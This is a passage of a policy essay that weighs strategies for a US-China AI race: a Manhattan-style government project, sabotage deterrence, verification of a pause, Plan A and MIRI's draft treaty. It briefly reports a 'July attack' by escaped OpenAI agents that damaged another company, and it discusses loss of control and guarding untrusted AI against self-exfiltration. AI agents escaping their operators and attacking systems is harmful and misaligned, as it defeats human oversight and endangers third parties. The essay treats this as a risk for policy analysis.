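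Secrecy also has disadvantages for safety. In a classified project, outside evaluators like METR's staff at Anthropic would need security clearances, and officials could forbid them from publishing anything. The public knows about the July attack partly because it hit another company and independent firms reported on it. A government might keep a similar accident secret to avoid helping its rivals.

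Congress could demand some oversight. Franklin Roosevelt hid the Manhattan Project from most members of Congress, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. Aschenbrenner wants to avoid this and suggests that the Senate confirm the AI project's key officials. Those officials would answer to people outside the project, though senators might find it hard to judge a system that only its builders could test.

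### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions that usually motivate a race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, a state would have to overcome three dangers to win, each resulting from the same power that made superintelligence worth racing for.

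A single US government project could provoke a war with China. An AI that could neutralise China's nuclear deterrent would leave China at America's mercy, so China would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. China might hope that a cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centres and chip factories would stay limited, because the US would not want a nuclear war either. In a war game about a race to transformative AI, players who fell behind regularly turned to military force.

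Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger:

- China does not realise what superintelligence would mean. But then it is not racing, and the US has no reason to race.
- The US hides its progress. This is unlikely to work, because such a project would need enormous data centres and large amounts of electricity.
- China expects to win, and so has no need to attack. That requires a very close race, in which neither side can spare time for safety.

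Better security does not solve the problem, because China has a stronger reason to attack if it cannot keep up by stealing the research.

A state that avoided war would still have to control its own AI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely control is to fail, but they point out that a system able to defeat the world's armies could also destroy the state that built it. They also think the state's advantage would be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, because rivals could match or disrupt slower progress. Control is probably hardest when AI improves that fast, since a method that works on one system might fail on a much stronger one built soon afterwards.

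The last danger is that a successful project might end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect. An AI that gave a country power over its enemies would also give the few people who controlled it power over everyone else at home. They could stage a coup far more easily, and democracy would depend on their goodwill. If the project worked quickly and secretly, the public would have no chance to decide how to prevent this.

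### How a defender can resist

The argument works well against Aschenbrenner's plan for a long lead. If a few months can be decisive, China would see an American lead of a year or two as a sign that it was about to lose. Nobody could enforce his promise of non-interference once the United States had a complete advantage, though a government might still choose to trust the promise rather than start a war between nuclear powers.

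The first of the three ways out is more plausible than it seems. If Chinese companies took superintelligence more seriously than the Chinese government did, the US would have a reason to race the companies, and the Chinese government would not yet have a reason to attack the US. This could not last if the US government announced a project and said its purpose was military dominance.

Defenders can also reject the assumption that superintelligence would certainly give a decisive advantage. If a rival thought the chance was, say, 30 percent, it might well try to catch up rather than start a war over a danger that would probably never materialise. But this reply also weakens the case for the project, because if a rival's victory is less likely to lead to domination, preventing it justifies taking less risk.

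Katzke and Futerman's paper includes an example in which building superintelligence is the better choice for a state acting alone. The US thinks that building it has a 10 percent chance of ending in loss of control, and that holding back leaves a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which the US considers as bad as loss of control. Katzke and Futerman respond that the dangers of war and of political upheaval at home change the calculation. In this example, those dangers would have to add more than an 11 percent chance of disaster before holding back became the better choice. They might be that large, but the paper does not estimate them.

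The Manhattan Trap gives illustrative payoffs for two rival states. A state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only the other races. This is a stag hunt, so a state that is sure its rival will race should race too. The paper is therefore a strong argument for an agreement, but it does not show that a state should hold back without one.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

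In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also expect rivals to interfere with a bid for dominance, but they hope the prospect of sabotage will keep the peace by leaving states little to gain from trying. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to use AI to gain control over the others, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They could begin by spying and secretly corrupting training runs, then launch open cyberattacks on data centres, and finally bomb them.

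The authors therefore oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They think that China would not accept permanent inferiority and that a huge secret facility would be easy to notice and attack. They recommend that states make clear what would provoke sabotage and build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

If this deterrent works, it also makes slowing down alone safer, because a country that did so could still stop a rival from taking over. If sabotage, without starting a war, halved the chance of losing the lead in the base case, the break-even risk would fall from 22 to 12 percent. If one in five successful acts of sabotage led to a war as bad as a catastrophe, the break-even risk would fall only to 15 percent.

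But deterrence requires each side to see what the other is doing. Satellites can find a data centre and show roughly how much power it uses, but they cannot show whether its chips are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. If AI improved itself within weeks, a rival might notice too late. An attack might also cause only a short delay, because the owner could keep copies of the model elsewhere.

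Mistakes are another danger. Even OpenAI was slow to trace the July attack to its own agents. If escaped American agents damaged a Chinese data centre, Beijing might mistake the accident for sabotage and retaliate before anyone in the US understood what had happened.

A government project could make all this more dangerous. Chinese leaders may already suspect that American companies serve the state, and a merged laboratory under military command would confirm it. The forecasters in the 2025 workshop gave a 46 percent chance that the armed forces or intelligence agencies would control a project if there was one. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* warns that even confident predictions of a government project could lead other nations to start their own.

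The atomic analogy is also of limited use to planners. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear comparisons are leading AI policy astray. One difference is that the Manhattan Project was secret from the start, whereas AI companies already sell their models around the world.

### Who would be in command?

Aschenbrenner thinks leaving superintelligence with private companies would be more dangerous than putting it in a government project. The companies' chief executives might become powerful enough to overthrow the government without their employees' help, because AI would do most of the work. He trusts the state more because laws, courts and generals who would refuse illegal orders have kept the American military from seizing power, though it is already strong enough to do so.

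But obedient AI could replace the generals as easily as the employees, so Katzke and Futerman want superintelligence to follow constitutional principles even when its operators order otherwise. Developers would have to know how to build this in, and someone outside the project would have to check that they had. Aschenbrenner also expects a coalition of democracies to provide some checks, but allies could restrain the US only if they had real control over the chips or the model.

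Forethought tentatively opposes a single Western project, mainly because it would concentrate power. With several companies near the frontier, if one tried to seize control, the others could use their own AI to detect or resist the attempt. Merging the companies would remove those competitors and bring the combined project closer to the armed forces. Forethought also thinks that ending competition between Western companies might not slow the race with China, which might respond by speeding up.

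Some invented numbers illustrate how concentrated power could outweigh a gain in safety. Suppose that companies left alone have a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which is worth 0, and that a government project would reduce that chance to 20 percent. In both cases, a rival has a 10 percent chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. In the remaining futures, one's own side wins safely, which is worth 1 if democracy survives and 0.3 if someone uses the AI to seize power. If someone seizes power after 5 percent of the companies' wins, leaving the companies alone has an expected value of 0.63.

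The project does better only if the chance that someone seizes power after it wins is below about 25 percent. If the project also has a 5 percent chance of provoking a war as bad as a catastrophe, that limit falls to 18 percent. On these numbers, someone who trusts the government to keep the chance of a power seizure under 10 percent should favour the project, while someone who puts it at one in three should oppose the project, even though it prevents a third of the catastrophes.

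A country could get much of the benefit without a merger. The government could protect several laboratories from spies and set one speed limit for all of them. In Gan's model, such a limit reduces the danger as much as common ownership would. A merger would also pool the laboratories' compute, which could make American AI development even faster. It would put one person in charge who could order a pause overnight, but that power would help only if that person took the danger seriously.

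## How far could an agreement with China remove the dilemma?

If China agreed to slow down too, the US would be less likely to lose its lead by slowing, so q in the break-even formula would fall.

How far q falls depends on how likely China is to cheat and whether inspectors would catch it in time. Suppose both countries agree to a pause long enough that the US would lose its lead if China secretly kept going, and there is a 30 percent chance that China would try. If nobody could detect the cheating, q would be 30 percent. With the other inputs at their base values, the break-even risk would also be 30 percent, compared with 22 percent for slowing alone. If inspectors could catch two attempts in three in time for the US to respond, the break-even risk would fall to 12 percent. If they could catch nine in ten, it would fall to 4 percent, which is below the median estimates in surveys of AI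 researchers.

### How long would cheating take to pay?

Suppose China is six months behind when both countries pause. The AI Futures Project estimates that, without new American models to copy, a secret project as large as China's whole AI effort would progress at about half China's usual speed. At that speed, it would take a year to catch up. A project with only a few hidden chips would take much longer. If quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, closing a given lead in model capability would take roughly the following times.

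| Share of China's compute in the secret project | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| A quarter | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| 4% | 2½ years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.5% | 4 years | 8 years | 16 years |

The US would have to discover the project and restart its own research within that time. That time would be shorter if the project stole American research, or if AI was already doing most of the work.

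The margin also shrinks as a pause goes on, as Gan (2026) shows in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a companion to the model of competing laboratories. Gan assumes that a cheating country can secretly use all its chips, and that compute keeps doubling every six months while both sides pause. China starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats at once. If it waits a year, it needs only 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, only 5.7, because it has more chips by then. Inspectors who take ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

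Gan's scenario also suggests that the main benefit of an agreement is a longer pause. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. A 12-month pause by the US alone lowers it to 29 percent, and a joint pause of the same length lowers it only slightly more, to 27 percent. But the US can't pause alone for more than 12 months without losing its lead. A joint pause can last longer, and the risk falls to 7 percent after 24 months and 2.3 percent after 36.

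Those figures assume that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other's project. If the second project also finished, the risk would be 79 percent with a 24-month joint pause and 99 percent with a race. In the model, much of that risk comes from China's slower safety research, so an agreement would reduce the risk much more if it also required both countries to do the same safety work.

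Inspection doesn't have to be perfect to deter cheating. In Gan's example, each country scores 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other side doesn't respond in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of catching it in time reaches 32 percent. At that rate, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three, so a government that wanted to stop a cheater from succeeding, and not only deter cheating, would need stricter inspection.

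As the time available shrinks, inspection must become faster, which makes it cost more. After about 19 months, it costs more than either country gains from the agreement. If inspection cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, neither country would sign. The payoffs are invented, so these figures are not forecasts, but the limit depends heavily on how fast compute grows. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the limit would fall from 19 months to 11.

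### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation written as a story in which the US and China make a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the plan on Astral Codex Ten.

The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories can make them, so auditors can follow each chip to a licensed customer. Older chips are mostly in data centres too large to hide easily, and sales records help find the rest. The project estimates that this search would locate 98.5 percent of them. The chips then go to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can check what the other is doing. Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

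Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek continue to train models in these data centres, but only up to a shared limit on capability, which both countries raise together. The companies publish their research, so outsiders can see how they train their models. The plan holds back new algorithms and relies mainly on more compute for progress, because a hidden project could copy an algorithm but not chips.

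In the mid-2030s, both sides pause when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. They don't assume these systems are aligned, so guards search people who enter or leave the data centres, network connections are so slow that a model would need decades to copy itself out, and AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour. Billions of AI copies work on alignment, and the countries go on to superintelligence only when they are confident of the results.

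The plan doesn't recommend waiting indefinitely, partly because arms agreements tend to collapse. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. Better chips and algorithms would also make dangerous training easier to hide. The project calculates that a secret effort with the missing 1.5 percent of chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, so the plan aims to finish before then.

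### The draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, wants to stop AI development much earlier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft agreement. It would let people keep using existing AI but prevent anyone from building more capable general systems, possibly for decades.

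The draft would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

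An agreement would need to limit research as well as training, because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third of the previous year's level. After a little over four years, an unmonitored training run could achieve what takes 10²⁴ operations today. The draft agreement therefore bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training used only approved methods.

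The US and China would lead an executive council and bring in other countries, because an agreement between the two alone might last only a couple of years before someone else caught up. Members could impose sanctions on a country that pursued superintelligence and eventually disrupt its work by other means.

| | Plan A | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on AI | Rises to the level of the best human experts, then stays there for about five years | Stops more capable general AI from the start |
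| Research | Published, with limits on new algorithms | Banned if it leads towards superintelligence |
| Work on alignment | Mostly by AI under close guard | Mostly by people |
| Superintelligence | About 2040 | Only when developers can build it safely, possibly after decades |
| If alignment is easy | Benefits arrive soon | The world waits longer than necessary |
| If guarded AI can't be trusted | Its help may be useless or dangerous | The danger doesn't arise |

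The choice between them depends mainly on whether people could get honest alignment research from AI they don't trust. Scher and colleagues doubt it, because an AI weak enough to control may be too weak to solve alignment. They also want to stop before AI can automate AI research, because after that point inspectors would have to control how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones. Progress in 2026 has made that part of the draft harder to apply. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so a limit on new training would still leave both countries with powerful research assistants.

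Gan's clock is a bigger problem for Plan A. The plan lets compute grow throughout, and its pause lasts far longer than the 19 months in Gan's example. Inspectors would see nearly all the chips, so a secret project could use few of them. But a country that openly left the agreement could use all of its chips in a much faster race than the one it had avoided.

### Where diplomacy stands

Negotiations between the two governments have not come close to either design. At a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi set up a US-China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but didn't say which incidents would count or what each government would have to disclose. China's State Council confirmed both measures,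 and the White House said the next exchange would take place by November (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

Days later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2 October 2026). He announced the voluntary accord with American companies at about the same time. But the dialogue with China continued, and on 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the leaders' next meeting would advance the dialogue, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

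Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. It is unclear whether this conversation was the exchange due by November, or whether the dialogue also held a separate session. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on AI safety, but this account goes further than Bessent's and deserves caution until either government explains what the guardrails are.

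In Shenzhen, Xi and Trump still disagreed about regulation. Xi called for safety coordination, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, the US had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips.

None of the commitments either government has described would slow AI development or let one country inspect the other's data centres, so they hardly change q. The incident channel could still stop one side from mistaking an accident for sabotage. It also resembles the first stage of MIRI's plan, which starts with confidence-building measures and adds restrictions as political support grows. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

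### Would either side sign?

Even if both governments feared a catastrophe, they would have to agree on who kept the lead. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that Plan A offers China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the terms Washington would find hardest to accept. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment.

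Gan's model supports part of this objection. In the main example, each country expects to end an open race with half of the control over AI. If the US expects 55 percent, China gains less from the agreement and has more reason to cheat, so the agreement can last only 11 months instead of 19. At 60 percent, it lasts less than three months. A deal that froze the American lead would probably have to give China something in return, such as access to finished models or a share of the profits.

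*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China would think it needed a deal. China already leads in batteries, electricity and industrial robots, and its government may not believe that being eight months behind in AI could be fatal. Someone from the AI Futures Project replied that if China caught up, the US would have more reason to want a deal, because whichever country is falling behind gains most from stopping. But the leading country would also have to agree, and Trump sees the American lead as a reason not to slow down.

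A government that thought a catastrophe impossible would gain very little from an agreement. By Gan's formulas, it would still save some development costs by pausing, but it would cheat unless the chance of detection was at least 70 percent. Inspection that strict would cost several times what the government gained. Better monitoring is unlikely to make up for a president who thinks the risk is imaginary, unless that president wants a deal for other reasons.

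Auditors inspecting a data centre might learn how to sabotage it or steal its models. Arms control is rare partly because letting others verify compliance can also expose a country to attack. Plan A would allow each side to destroy the other's AI chips if the agreement failed. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts might disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. A country that depended less on AI might also destroy the chips to weaken its rival.

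The same critic complains that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In the story, when a Chinese company makes a worrying discovery, the two presidents argue and threaten each other until they agree to ban it. The project replied that even this would be better than the present situation, and that it would welcome a better procedure. The reply is fair if the alternative is an uncontrolled race, but governments would probably want more detailed rules before giving each other power over much of their economies.

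Hidden chips would matter most if someone discovered a far more efficient way to build AI. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader wanted to ban researchers from sharing such discoveries. Another replied that if the American and Chinese governments both knew the method, each could secretly use it on a few computers. Inspecting large data centres would then not be enough. Research limits might delay this, but they would also make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe.

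Critics also worry that governments that can inspect every large data centre might be able to read much of what people ask AI to do. Scher and colleagues accept that inspectors could abuse their powers, but they think an unrestricted race would be more likely to end in authoritarian rule. Limiting inspectors' legal powers and using technology that checks how chips are running without revealing users' data would reduce the problem, though much of that technology is still at an early stage.

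### Slowing first, with a condition

A country could slow AI development for a limited time without waiting for a complete treaty, and extend the slowdown only if its rival slowed down too. This differs from Anthropic's offer to slow if other developers do, because one side goes first. It also differs from unilateral slowing, because the slowdown ends if the rival doesn't respond.

For example, the US could run frontier research at half speed for three months and ask China to admit inspectors to its largest training sites. If half of China's progress comes from copying American work, the slowdown would shrink a six-month American lead by less than one month. If China can keep up its pace without copying, the lead would shrink by a month and a half. The US would extend the slowdown if China accepted inspectors and return to full speed if it refused.

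Suppose the risk of catastrophe from racing is 15 percent. In the base case, racing scores 0.85 and slowing alone for longer scores 0.81, so the US should not slow down unconditionally. It could instead offer to slow down on the condition that China responds. If China did, the chance of losing the lead might fall to 5 percent and China's own risk to 20 percent, which would raise the score to about 0.90. If China ignored the offer, the US would go back to racing, but the lost time might have added 2 percentage points to the chance of losing, for a score of 0.84. The offer is worth making if the chance that China responds is more than about one in six. If the lost time added 5 points instead, that chance would have to be above one in three.

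*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a state could show rivals that it is holding back. It argues that the US would restrain itself for its own benefit, even if its adversaries also gained, so restraint would not be a concession. China might still see a short slowdown as weakness or a trick, particularly if the US imposed new chip controls at the same time. To convince China, the US would have to let Chinese observers confirm that research had slowed, without showing them how to build the models.

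Efforts to restrain nuclear testing have both failed and succeeded. The US, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviet Union suddenly resumed in 1961. In June 1963, President John F. Kennedy announced that the US would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. Within two months, the three countries had signed a treaty banning such tests. Each could detect the others' explosions from far away, whereas an AI training run in an ordinary data centre is much harder to recognise.

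The US threat to resume racing also has to be credible. Gan finds that if an immediate race had an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the US would rather keep waiting than respond to a Chinese violation. China would know this and could cheat safely. After about six months of safety research, a race would be less dangerous and the threat would become credible. A government too afraid of a race to resume one could not convincingly make its slowdown conditional on China's, but at that level of risk it would often have good reason to slow down even if China did not.
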